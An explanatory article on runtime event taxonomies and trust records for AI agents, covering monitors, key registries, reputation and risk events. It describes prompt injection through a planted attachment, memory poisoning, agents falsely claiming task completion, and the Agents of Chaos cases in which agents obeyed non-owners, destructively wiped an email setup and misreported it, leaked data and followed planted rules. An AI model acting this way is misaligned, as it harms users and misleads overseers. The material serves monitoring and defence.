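# Event taxonomies for monitoring AI agents: what belongs in an agent's trust record

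## What runtime events and trust records are

A runtime event is a structured, time-stamped record of one thing that happened while an AI agent was working, such as a call to a payment service, a refusal, or a request for permission. A trust record is the history of such events for one agent, which people consult when deciding what that agent may do. For example, a retailer might use one to decide whether an agent that handled small refunds last month should handle larger ones this month. Engineers have kept software logs for decades, but mainly to find out why something broke, so much of what they log doesn't help with this kind of decision.

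*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. In the agents now on the market, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, and humans approve few of the steps. An auditor can read an ordinary program's code to see what it will do, but an agent's model picks each action and its details, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, as it runs, so the auditor has to look at what actually happened.

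### The loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a typical agent loop, which Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message for the user without requesting another call.

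So the model can use the payment system only by sending a request to other software, and the operator can stop or record the action there. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent software kit, explains that operators can approve some tools in advance, block others, or require approval for everything. When the software denies a call, the loop continues, and the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

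Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, including any tool calls in between, while Anthropic uses it to mean one round trip of model output and tool results. Anthropic's sample session, in which the agent repairs some failing tests, counts as four turns under Anthropic's definition and one under Bolin's. "Errors per turn" may therefore not measure the same thing when two vendors report it.

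### Traces, spans and events

Monitoring software usually stores an agent's work as traces and spans. A trace is the record of one whole task, and a span is one timed operation within it, such as a model call or a tool execution. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data, has conventions for agent spans that label tool executions `execute_tool`. Some systems write the beginning and end of a span as two separate events.

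Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives the event an exact form. His subject is runtime verification, the checking of a running program against written rules, and his events are tuples:

*e* = ⟨*ι*, *a*, *k*, *t*, *d*⟩

Here *ι* is an identifier, *a* the adapter (the software that observed the activity), *k* the kind of event, *t* the time and *d* the data. A trace is a finite sequence of events with distinct identifiers, in order of arrival, which may differ from the order of their timestamps. Ferrando standardises the envelope, meaning the fields that every event shares, such as source, kind and time. He leaves the payload, the content particular to one event, to whatever each source exposes. No single form fits both a payment, which has an amount, and an email, which has a recipient.

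He also separates observation events, which only report activity, from decision events, which can prevent an operation because they hold it until the monitors have responded.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A retailer's agent answers complaints and may refund up to €200.

1. The agent starts a session under the retailer's credential.
2. It reads a customer's complaint.
3. It opens an attachment, which contains an instruction addressed to the agent.
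4. It tries to refund €480, and the payment service refuses.
5. It asks for a higher limit.
6. It refers the case to a human, stating 90% confidence that €480 is due.
7. The human approves €80.
8. The agent pays €80.
9. Its confirmation email includes another customer's address.
10. The next day the customer reopens the case.

No money moved in step 4, so a ledger of completed payments would contain only a single refund of €80, well inside the limit. Ferrando insists on keeping attempts and effects apart because a rejected request belongs in the audit history but not in the sequence of completed effects. Confusing the two can also lead a monitor to block legitimate payments. If the monitor goes into permanent violation after the €480 attempt, and the policy blocks every violation, it will also block the €80 payment in step 8, which is proper.

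### Raw and derived events

A raw event records what happened without any judgement, such as "the agent opened the attachment". A derived event records a judgement about raw events, made by a fixed rule, a second language model or a person. One example is "prompt injection detected". Prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, which the agent may follow as if its user had given it.

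*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the mechanism as a short algorithm. The monitor observes an event, appends it to the trace, and tests every safety property against the trace so far. If a property fails, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls the action back or escalates, and emits a new event of type `safety_violation`. If the test is inconclusive, the monitor advances a watchdog counter for that property. Because the verdict also becomes an event, a careless reader may treat it as the same kind of fact as the payment.

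Detectors make mistakes. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns that when a language model judges stored output, text that merely resembles prompt injection can trigger needless alerts. It therefore makes sense to keep the raw event unchanged and record the judgement beside it, along with how confident the judge was. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework that scores traces after the agent has finished, does roughly this. Each of its modules returns a score from 0 to 100 and a separate confidence value, which it estimates from the agreement between fixed checks, semantic similarity and language-model judges. Keeping the raw events also lets the operator run a better detector over them later, which is impossible if the log holds only verdicts.

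An agent's statements about its own work need separate handling. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a pattern in which a weather agent politely declines an out-of-scope request while its trace contains calls to tools it never declared. Judged on its text alone, the response would score high. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks and confirmed false claims of completion from every model. An agent's statement is a raw event, but it establishes only that the agent made the claim. In the refund case, evidence for step 7 therefore has to come from the system in which the human clicked "approve", not from the agent's report of the approval.

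There is also a hard limit on what any detector can recover. Ferrando states it as a condition. Let *b*(*τ*) be the correct answer to some question about a trace *τ*, and obs(*τ*) the part of the trace that the monitor sees. The monitor can answer exactly only if, for all admissible traces *τ* and *τ*′,

obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ*′) ⇒ *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ*′)

A log must distinguish between any two histories that call for different answers. If it omits amounts, a request for €480 looks the same as one for €80, and no later analysis of the log can tell them apart. Ferrando ran a small constructed test in which an agent needed approval for each incident before it could publish a report on it. With all the event data, his monitors stopped all six unsafe requests and allowed both legitimate ones. When he erased the label tying events to incidents, the monitors allowed a report on one incident based on approval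 for another. When he withheld the events from one of the two sources, the monitors blocked both legitimate reports.

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and the data is held by several companies that do not share it. They recommend logging selectively and monitoring high-stakes deployments more closely. That seems right, but someone then has to choose which fields to log before anyone knows which questions will come up.

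### Five families

One way of sorting the events is by the question that each helps to answer about the agent.

- Identity events concern who acted and on whose authority: the start of a session under a credential, a change of model version, a delegation to another agent.
- Risk events concern harm or the threat of it, such as a prompt injection, an attempt to use a tool beyond its limits, or personal data exposure (the disclosure of information about an identifiable person to someone not entitled to it).
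- Reliability events concern whether the work got done and stayed done. A failed tool call is one, and so is a completed payment or a reopened case.
- Autonomy events mark the boundary between the agent's decisions and other people's. They include approvals, privilege requests (for access or authority beyond what the agent holds) and escalations, in which the agent refers a decision to a human or a higher authority.
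- Calibration events concern the match between stated confidence and results. Of the claims that an agent makes at 90% confidence, about 90% should prove right, so this family needs both the stated figure and the eventual outcome.

The ten steps of the refund fall out as follows.

| Step | Family | Recorded directly | Needs a detector | Known only later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Session start | Identity | Session and credential | – | – |
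| 2. Complaint | Reliability | Successful read | – | – |
| 3. Attachment | Risk | Opening of the file | Presence of a prompt injection | – |
| 4. €480 attempt | Risk | Request and refusal | Any link to the attachment | – |
| 5. Higher limit | Autonomy | Privilege request | – | – |
| 6. Referral | Autonomy, calibration | Escalation and the 90% figure | – | Whether €480 was due |
| 7. Human decision | Autonomy | Approval of €80 | – | – |
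| 8. Payment | Reliability | Transfer of €80 | – | Whether it settled the complaint |
| 9. Email | Risk | Sending of the message | Exposure of personal data | – |
| 10. Reopened case | Reliability | – | – | The reopening itself |

Steps 3 and 9 look harmless in the raw log, which shows a file opened and an email sent. The detector for step 9 has to determine whose address is in the email, because the customer's own address may properly appear there. The attempt at step 4 came after the planted instruction, but that order doesn't establish that the instruction caused it, since the agent might have arrived at €480 from the complaint alone.

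A live monitor cannot fill the last column. Step 10 happens after the agent's trace has closed, probably in a different system, and reaches the trust record only if someone joins the two by case number. The 90% in step 6 is even harder to judge. The human's €80 counts against it, but the human may have been wrong, and the customer who reopened the case may have been complaining about the money or the email. Some weaknesses do not appear in a single trace, however long one waits. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated each task five times, the scores for between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the configuration, did not stay within one band.

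Published schemes organize the same information differently. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, groups 18 event types into five categories that follow the stages of execution, which is useful for finding bottlenecks. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists core events from `intent.received` to `audit.recorded`, including `trust.evaluated`, so a judgement of trust is itself logged as an event. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging standard, makes identity and trust level mandatory fields of every record rather than event types.

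AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* has the categories closest to the five families, though they overlap only partly. It scores agents on accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. AWS caps an agent's safety score according to how often operators reject its proposals, so if they reject 30%, the score cannot exceed 70. This treats a human overruling the agent as safety data, whereas the table above lists it as an autonomy event. Neither choice is wrong, but a count of "safety events" means little unless the reader knows which scheme produced it.

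### The record and the score

A trust score is a number, or a set of numbers, computed from a trust record. The two are easy to confuse because products often display only the score, but they tend to be separate in code. One open-source Rust library documented on Docs.rs defines a trust record with eight fields, none of which is a score: actor, action, approver, outcome, references to evidence, trace identifier, time, and the agent's level of autonomy at that time. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit computes its scores in one component and keeps the audit log in another.

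The same record can produce different scores under different rules, and the choice of rule can matter more than the events. AWS computes its score from the agent's last 50 actions. The refund agent makes about seven tool calls per case, so if each counts as an action, the exposed address in step 9 drops out of the calculation after about seven more cases, though it remains in the stored history. Red Hat, by contrast, sets the whole score to zero if the agent calls an undeclared tool even once in any test.

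Two scores for the same agents can also be almost uncorrelated. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) sampled the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and had a language model rate three comments from each. The agents' average ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with their upvotes. The paper treats this as a failure of upvotes, but upvotes and the model's rubric could equally be measuring different things. Without an independent check on which agents deserved trust, we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

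*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for a given task. An agent with an excellent history may still fall short for a high-stakes job. It may also have built that history by accepting only easy work. A single score would hide this, so the paper recommends a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a context. *AgentReputation* (2026) also argues against single scores, because skill at debugging is poor evidence of skill at security auditing.

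A trust record doesn't help if its entries are unreliable. ERC-8004 is a protocol that lets clients post feedback about AI agents on public blockchains, where they can revoke an entry but not delete it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ERC-8004 data from three chains up to May 2026 and found that few entries were based on a verifiable interaction. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fake identities. Without those reviewers' entries, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, had no valid feedback left. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was under six US cents on every chain.

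## Identity events: tying a record to one agent

Fake reviewers are one identity problem in ERC-8004. Another is that the protocol ties an agent's reputation to a wallet address, so an operator can replace the software behind that address and keep the ratings, as Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity*. Identity events therefore have to cover both who controls a name and what software is running under it. Cryptographic keys are fairly good evidence of who controls the name, but they reveal very little about the software.

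### Claiming a name

The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) proposes a public log for each agent. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can post to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. As an individual draft, it carries no endorsement, and it expires on 13 February 2027 unless the maintainer posts a new version. The project reports that its own registry uses the design for more than 600 agents.

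An agent first needs a key pair. It signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. To claim a name, it signs this string:

`1f916.key-bind.v1:<handle>:<public_key_b64url>`

The handle is the agent's name, and the last part is the public key in text form. A valid signature shows that whoever claimed the name holds the matching private key. If the retailer's refund agent claims `shop-refunds` this way, a payment service can later check that a request under that name comes from the same keyholder. The service can't tell from the key which model wrote the request, or whether a model wrote it.

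The registry keeps a log of events for each agent. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that entry. Every five minutes the registry signs a summary of the log. Outside parties called witnesses check that the new summary extends the last one they saw, then countersign it. If the registry later rewrites an old entry, an honest witness will notice.

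### Replacing and cancelling keys

Keys leak, and people who had access to them change jobs, so operators rotate keys (replace one with another under the same name) and revoke keys they no longer trust. The draft requires the registry to log every binding, rotation and revocation as an event in the agent's history.

Suppose a thief copies the refund agent's key on Monday, and the retailer revokes it at noon on Wednesday. On Friday someone produces a refund authorisation with a valid signature and last month's date. If the registry kept only a list of current keys, the list would show that the key is no longer valid but not when it was revoked. The payment service would have to either reject everything the agent ever signed with that key or accept the forgeries too. If the log records the revocation, the service can check whether the authorisation was logged before noon on Wednesday. It can't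 rely on the date on the authorisation, because a thief can write any date.

Authorisations logged between Monday and Wednesday remain doubtful because the thief's signatures look exactly like the agent's. According to the draft, operators can shorten this period but not eliminate it.

A revocation should carry a signature from the key it cancels. If someone revokes a key using only a registry credential, which works roughly like a login, the registry must label the entry as a weaker form of revocation.

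The draft has less detail on rotation. It requires a log entry when an agent's key changes but does not specify what signatures are needed. When a witness's key changes, it recommends signatures from both the old and new keys, because a single signature shows only that one party wanted the change. That rule would make sense for agents too. Without it, an intruder with the retailer's registry credential might be able to attach a new key to `shop-refunds` and inherit its good history. The rule would not stop a thief who has the old key, because the thief could supply both signatures.

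If an operator loses every key, the registry can restore the identity only through a recovery authority recorded in the log before the loss, such as an offline key or a group of keyholders. If none was recorded, the registry must not attach the name to a new key. An administrator may still restore the account, but the log has to show that an administrator did it, so that nobody mistakes the restoration for cryptographic proof.

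### What a signature is worth

Even a valid signature from a current key does not show who made it. The draft therefore requires a custody disclosure for each key, stating who or what holds it. Possible values include `self_held`, `platform_held`, `hsm` (a tamper-resistant hardware device) and `threshold(k,n)`, where *k* of *n* keyholders must cooperate. Software that checks a signature must display the custody value next to the result.

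Suppose the refund agent signs the statement "a human approved €80". If the key is `platform_held`, the hosting platform could have produced the signature without the agent or the human, so relying on the statement means trusting the platform. If the key is `threshold(2,3)`, with the retailer, the payment provider and an outside auditor each holding one share, the retailer can't produce the signature alone.

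The draft includes no method for checking the disclosure, so a retailer could declare `hsm` and keep the key in a text file. `self_held` also means less for an agent than for a person, because an operator with full control of the machine can make the agent sign anything. The 1F916 Protocol Project accepts this. It aims to make later edits to the record detectable, so that operators can't deny what they did.

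Checking signatures is also easy to get wrong. Two outside reviewers audited the project's own verification software, and each found a case where it checked a signature against a key taken from the file under test. A forger could have invented a history, signed it with a new key, put both in the file and passed the check. The revised draft requires at least one key to come from outside the file. As of August 2026, no independent team had rebuilt the software from the draft's text alone.

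### Linking the agent to a person

A key pair does not establish that an agent is acting for a real customer. In April, the credit-reporting company Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust to supply that link for online shopping by connecting a verified consumer, the consumer's device and the AI agent. In Experian's example, a shopper asks an agent to find noise-cancelling headphones, the agent prepares the purchase, and the shopper authorises it. Agent Trust then helps confirm to the shop that the agent is acting for a verified person. According to Experian's product page, *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, the service also checks the purchase, amount and merchant against what the consumer authorised.

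The Agent Record draft lets anyone check the registry's logs, so that nobody should have to trust the registry. A shop that uses Agent Trust has to rely on Experian, but it gets a named person to go to if there is a dispute, which a key cannot provide.

Experian's registry also keeps "dynamic trust scoring" for agents, based on their behaviour over time and "other risk signals", so that shops can approve agents with a good history and challenge or block those they can't verify. PPC Land's *Fastly gains Experian agent checks as 53% of web traffic turns automated* adds that an agent's score could fall if it drifts from the patterns of its registered human. Experian's announcement and product page do not mention this rule. If the rule exists, it will sometimes catch a hijacked agent, but it will also sometimes flag a legitimate shopper who is buying something unusual or shopping in an unfamiliar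 country.

An agent linked to a verified shopper can still be hijacked halfway through a visit. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Experian added the security company DataDome on 1 October to cover that gap. DataDome assesses what the agent does throughout the session and updates the trust signals as it goes. The company claims to use 5 trillion signals a day and to analyse each session in under two milliseconds. Rijo notes that the announcement does not define a signal and that nobody has audited its figures.

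Experian has not published which behaviours count, how much each one weighs, what scale the score uses, how long an incident affects it, or whether a new model changes it. Its public pages also don't explain how to contest a score. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* objects that businesses will depend on a number they can neither audit nor appeal. The article promotes services meant to fill this gap alongside registries like Experian's, so its remedy deserves some caution, but its complaint matches what Experian has disclosed. Experian may have an unadvertised appeals process, but a developer whose agent gets blocked has no public way to find out why.

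The Agent Record draft, by contrast, lets agents sign statements about one another but forbids registries from combining those statements into a single reputation score. The reader must therefore judge the events, which a shop can hardly do while a customer waits at the checkout.

### When is it still the same agent?

Hu and colleagues distinguish an agent's container, such as its name, key or wallet address, from the configuration that determines its behaviour. They adopt a breakdown of the configuration into six replaceable parts: model weights, orchestration code (which runs the agent's loop), memory, prompt, permitted tools and runtime context. They argue that if an operator replaces these parts one at a time, there is no definite answer to whether it is still the same agent.

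A trust record can manage without a definite answer to whether an agent is still the same after its model changes, as long as it's clear whether the old events still help with the decision at hand. The same retailer owes a customer her €80 whichever model it runs, but a new model matters a great deal when the retailer wants to predict wrong refunds.

Changes to an agent's prompt or tools can matter as much as a change of model. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that assigning a persona in the prompt can make a model's output up to six times as toxic. A new tool creates new ways to fail. An agent may have avoided leaking an address only because it had no email tool.

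Memory is vulnerable too. The same paper cites an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, using only ordinary queries. The Agent Record draft offers a partial defence called a seal. The agent logs a hash of its stored memory, then recomputes the hash at the start of the next session. If the two differ, the memory has changed since the seal. The seal doesn't detect false memories planted before it was made, because the logged hash already includes them.

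The draft defines no event for a change of model, prompt or tools. An operator could seal a hash of the prompt file in the same way. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the operator has no weights to hash and depends on the provider to announce changes. Hu and colleagues point out that providers often update models without notice.

**Copies.** Suppose the retailer runs 100 copies of the refund agent on a busy day, all signing with one key. Pooling their results is fine for estimating how often this configuration makes mistakes, and the evidence arrives 100 times faster. But if someone plants a false memory in one copy, the log can't show which one. Each copy needs its own session identifier or its own key under the shared name, and the draft allows an agent to have several keys.

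Outsiders can also make copies. Hu and colleagues describe "fork laundering", in which someone clones a trusted agent, modifies the clone and profits from its resemblance to the original. A key check will expose the clone if it uses the original's name, but not if it has a new name and is advertised as "just like `shop-refunds`".

**Agents that create agents.** Suppose the refund agent creates a helper to write its emails, and the helper exposes another customer's address. If the helper has its own name and disappears after the job, the refund agent's record stays clean. Any agent could protect its record by handing risky steps to disposable helpers. So creating an agent should be an identity event that names the parent and the authority it passed on, and the helper's failures should also count against the parent. The draft has no such event, although a parent could sign a statement about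 its child. A new agent's starting score is a separate matter, and Microsoft's toolkit sets it by rule.

### A new model overnight

If the refund agent's model is replaced overnight but its name, key, prompt and tools stay the same, should it keep its €200 limit?

Take some invented figures. The old model decided *n*₀ = 2,000 refunds and got *e*₀ = 20 wrong, an error rate of 1%. The new one has decided *n*₁ = 50 and got *e*₁ = 2 wrong. The retailer can combine them by giving each old case a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

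estimated error rate = (*w* × *e*₀ + *e*₁) / (*w* × *n*₀ + *n*₁)

| Treatment of the old cases | *w* | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 1.1% |
| Discount | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| Reset | 0 | 4.0% |

Suppose the retailer withdraws the limit when the estimated error rate reaches 2%, and the new model's true error rate is 4%. If the retailer keeps the whole record, the estimate will take about 1,000 refunds to reach 2%, and about 40 of those refunds will be wrong. With the discount, it will take about 50 refunds.

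Resetting avoids this, but it throws away a lot of information. Two errors in 50 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.5% to 14%, and a model exactly as good as the old one would make at least two errors in 50 about 9% of the time. With no earlier record, the new model would need to process roughly 150 refunds in a row without an error before the retailer could be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%. A human would probably have to check every refund until then.

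Some of the old events also have little to do with the model. If the exposed address came from a faulty email template, the new model will use the same template, and a retailer that wiped the record would lose the warning. A strict reset rule would also be easy to abuse, because an operator with a bad record could clear it by changing one word of the prompt.

Discounting is a sensible compromise, but the 0.05 is a guess about how similar the two models are, not a figure taken from the record. The retailer can improve the guess by running the new model on a few hundred old complaints before it goes live and comparing its decisions with the old ones. This test can't show how customers would have responded to the new decisions, and some of the old decisions may have been wrong.

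On balance, the retailer should keep every old event, log the model change between the old events and the new ones, and discount only the score. It should also lower the limit until the tests or the new cases justify restoring it. Hu and colleagues want a stricter rule that cryptographically links an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They acknowledge that how fine-grained this link should be is an open problem. This problem is serious for an agent that writes to its memory after every case, because applying the rule literally would reset its reputation several times an hour.

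### Can software have a reputation?

Hu and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than choosing a weight. Reputation, they argue, does two jobs. It informs people who might deal with someone, and it punishes bad conduct by taking away future business. They list eight conditions for this to work:

- The same party persists over time.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- It deals with others repeatedly.
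- Both it and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its conduct.
- Losing its reputation hurts.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from its punishment.

Humans roughly meet these conditions because each has one body, which persists, can suffer and is hard to copy. An agent's parts are replaceable, its persona changes with its prompt, and copying it takes almost no effort. Its weights also stay fixed while it works, so punishment has no lasting effect on it. The paper illustrates this with a "virtual jail". If a note in an agent's context says that it has been punished, the agent may write something contrite, but the effect disappears when the context is cleared.

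On this view, a reputation system is harmful as well as ineffective. An agent could build an excellent rating by completing thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, then exploit it on one large job. Users would trust the rating, and operators would escape some of the blame. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents and that people should constrain them in advance and monitor them in real time.

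One reply is that a record can inform people even if its subject doesn't care about it, as crash tests inform car buyers. For this purpose, only some of the eight conditions matter, mainly persistence, predictability and observation. Hu and colleagues answer that silent changes and deliberate good behaviour under evaluation make an agent's score systematically misleading. A car, unlike an agent, stays materially the same after the test.

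That answer is convincing for an anonymous agent whose operator can change anything unseen, but much less so for a known configuration. In the repeated runs by Sediqin and colleagues, every configuration scored consistently on more than half of the tasks, which is far from perfect but still gives a retailer some information. The proposal to reset reputation after each change also makes sense only if a record is worth having between changes. Hu and colleagues accept that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated communities of agents, succeeds where identities persist, configurations stay the same and nobody is cheating.

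The other reply is that the record gives the operator a reason to prevent misbehavior. The retailer loses money and customers when its agent misbehaves, and it can switch back to the old model. Hu and colleagues agree that this works where an identifiable operator can bear the consequences. They expect it to fail as chains of delegation lengthen, because the human at the end takes the blame for things they barely controlled. It fails completely when nobody is left to blame, as with an abandoned agent that is still running.

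The refund agent is an easy case because everyone knows who runs it. Still, the record has to attach to the retailer as well as to `shop-refunds`, or the retailer can open `shop-refunds-2` and start with a clean record. Experian's link to a verified person makes a fresh start harder, but it may penalize the wrong party. If a shopping agent misbehaves because of a flaw in its model, the score of that shopper's agent falls, while the developer who could fix the flaw is not one of the three parties the link connects.

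So the critique refutes the idea that a low score will teach an agent to behave, and it gives good reason to distrust ratings in open markets where new identities are easy to create. It does not show that a retailer should ignore a version-by-version record of its own agent. But even an accurate record covers only past behavior, and a hidden instruction in the next attachment can turn a well-rated agent against its user within seconds, so the payment service should keep refusing the €480 payment however good the score is.

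## Risk events: prompt injection, tool misuse and exposure of personal data

Three steps in the refund case belong to the risk family: the planted instruction in the attachment (step 3), the refused attempt to pay €480 (step 4) and the email containing another customer's address (step 9). A stranger planted the instruction, the agent requested the €480, and the leaked address may have harmed a customer, so a simple count of three risk events wouldn't measure anything in particular.

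### Causes, events and impacts

Banks had this problem well before anyone sold AI agents, because they have to record losses from fraud, mistakes and system failures in a form that regulators can compare. They separate the cause of a loss, the event itself and its impact. Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, applies the same scheme to agents:

- The cause is the weakness or trigger that starts the sequence, such as a prompt injection.
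- The event is the operational failure, such as an unauthorised payment.
- The impact is the consequence, such as a financial loss or harm to a customer.

Politano complains that many AI risk registers list prompt injection as a risk when it is only a cause. The risk to the firm is an unauthorised payment, whatever triggers it. An incident can have several causes, and the firm should record every material impact. But it must choose a single primary event for each incident to avoid counting it twice.

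"Event" in this sense means a whole failure, which may appear in a log as a dozen runtime events, so "incident" is a less ambiguous word for it.

The usual list of prompt injection, tool misuse and data exposure mixes these layers. For example, a hidden instruction might lead an agent to search the customer database for something unrelated to its task, and the agent might then email the results to a stranger. The injection causes the tool misuse, which leads to the exposure. A log with one entry per item would show three problems, whereas Politano's register would show one incident with the injection as its cause. Each item can also occur alone, because agents sometimes ignore injections, overspend without one, or leak an address through a faulty template.

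EU banking rules handle the overlap by using both event types and attributes. The European Banking Authority's draft (2024) made the event types mutually exclusive, so each loss falls under exactly one. According to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts delegated regulation on RTS on operational risk requirements under CRR*, the adopted version has seven main types, including external fraud and system failures, and banks must also attach any attributes that apply, such as "model risk". ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* explains that an attribute can record a cause independently of the event type.

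An agent's log could work the same way. The operator would file the email to the stranger as an exposure and attach a "prompt injection" flag. An analyst could then count each incident once and still find every one that involved an injection.

Firms that start from a shared scheme can still classify risks differently, though. ORX's *Cause and impact operational risk reference taxonomy* notes that many firms' categories have drifted apart, especially for newer risks such as information security, even though they grew from the same international list. Agent vendors don't have a common list to start from.

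### One incident or three?

Step 3 is a possible cause. Step 4 is a near miss, because the payment service refused. Step 9 is a completed exposure.

If the planted instruction led to both the €480 request and the leaked address, all three steps are one incident. If a faulty email template leaked the address, there are at least two incidents, and the leak is unrelated to the attachment.

The retailer can check whether the planted instruction mentions an amount or a request for addresses, and can replay the complaint several times with and without the attachment. If the agent asks for €480 just as often without it, the attachment probably wasn't the cause. Until the retailer has done this, the log should list the steps separately and mark any link between them as a guess.

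One of Politano's rules makes this harder. It classifies an incident as "Unauthorized Execution" if hostile input redirected the agent, but as "Autonomous Policy Violation" if the agent exceeded its limits without outside manipulation. So the retailer can't name the event in step 4 until it knows the cause, even though the scheme was supposed to separate causes from events. A neutral label such as "attempted payment above limit", with an optional injection flag, avoids the problem.

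Politano also distinguishes exfiltration, in which data leaves the organisation, from leakage, in which the wrong person inside receives it. Under this rule step 9 is exfiltration, a word many readers would take to mean theft.

Counting the same incident more than once distorts an agent's record. Suppose two agents each leak one customer's address in a month because of a prompt injection. The first operator runs an injection detector, a tool monitor and an email scanner, and each logs the incident. The second runs only the email scanner. The first agent gets three marks against it and the second gets one, so the first looks three times as bad because its operator monitors it more closely. If each mark lowers a score, the operator has a reason to switch detectors off.

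Counting injections alone is also misleading, because the count mostly measures how many attackers an agent meets. Suppose one agent reads strangers' attachments all day, meets 40 injections and follows one, while another meets two and follows one. By count, the first agent looks 20 times as risky, but it followed 2.5% of the injections it met and the second followed 50%. An entry for an injection is useful only if the log also shows what the agent did next, and ignoring the injection should count in the agent's favour.

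The retailer should therefore keep every raw entry, give the entries from one incident a shared identifier, and count identifiers. The grouping is a judgement, so the retailer must be able to revise it when the replay results come in.

### Agents of Chaos

The refund case is an invented, simplified example. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what went wrong when researchers gave people real agents.

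The study's six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, stored memory and software tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran day and night on its own isolated virtual machine. The agents had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instruction files. Each had an owner with administrative control, but other people could talk to it too.

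For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. The paper documents eleven main cases, one of which the researchers ran after the two weeks ended. It also describes five tests that did not go as the researchers expected, mostly because the agents resisted.

The table assigns the eleven cases to the five families. The assignments and the judgements of fit are not the researchers' own.

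| Case | What happened | Families | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disproportionate response | To protect a non-owner's secret, an agent wiped its own email setup, then claimed that the secret was gone | Risk, reliability | Good |
| 2. Obeying non-owners | Agents ran commands for people with no authority over them, and one handed over 124 email records | Risk, identity | Good |
| 3. Sensitive data | An agent refused to give out a social security number, then disclosed the whole email containing it | Risk | Good |
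| 4. Loops | Two agents exchanged messages for about an hour and left background processes running with no end condition | Reliability | Poor |
| 5. Denial of service | An email server stopped working after a non-owner sent ten large attachments | Reliability | Poor |
| 6. Provider's values | The model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error" | Reliability, identity | Poor |
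| 7. Pressure through guilt | An agent gave in to ever larger demands from someone whose name it had published | Risk, autonomy | Partial |
| 8. False owner | An agent mistook a non-owner for its owner, deleted its memory files and reassigned administrative access | Identity, risk | Good |
| 9. Cooperation | Two agents with different setups worked out how to download research papers | Reliability | Good, but a success |
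| 10. Planted rules | An agent followed rules in a document that a non-owner could edit, and removed people from a chat server | Risk | Good |
| 11. Defamation | On a false owner's orders, an agent emailed a fabricated accusation to its contacts | Identity, risk | Poor |

Some tool misuse exceeds a technical limit, as when the refund agent asked for €480, but an agent can also misuse a tool within its permissions. The researchers had set no limits on tools, so the agent Ash broke no permission when it wiped its email setup in case 1, and the command worked. This was misuse because Ash did it for someone who had no right to ask.

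A log therefore has to record who requested each action. The entry "Returned 124 email records" could describe ordinary work for the owner or a serious exposure of data at a stranger's request. Ash asked for confirmation before the wipe, but it came from the same non-owner who wanted the secret deleted. If the log recorded only "approved", a reviewer would think Ash had been careful.

Ash's report was also wrong. Ash's owner could still see the email on the provider's website, because the wipe had affected only the local setup. The incident therefore produces both a risk entry for the destructive action and a reliability entry for the false report. The two entries should share an incident identifier, but they aren't duplicates.

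Case 4 fits these event types badly because every message was harmless and every tool call worked. The cost came from all the steps combined, so checking each log entry separately would not reveal it. The operator would need to set a budget for each task and log an event when the agent exceeds it.

Case 5 does not establish how much the agent was to blame for the outage. The agent was at fault for keeping a growing file on its conversations with a non-owner without telling its own owner. But the outage came after the non-owner had sent ten attachments of about 10 MB each, and the study did not test how much the agent's file contributed.

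In case 6, the log showed only an unknown error. A simple rule would mark the agent down for failing, but the researchers attributed the interruptions to the model provider. They inferred this from repeated failures on sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong publisher, and could not have done so from a single log entry.

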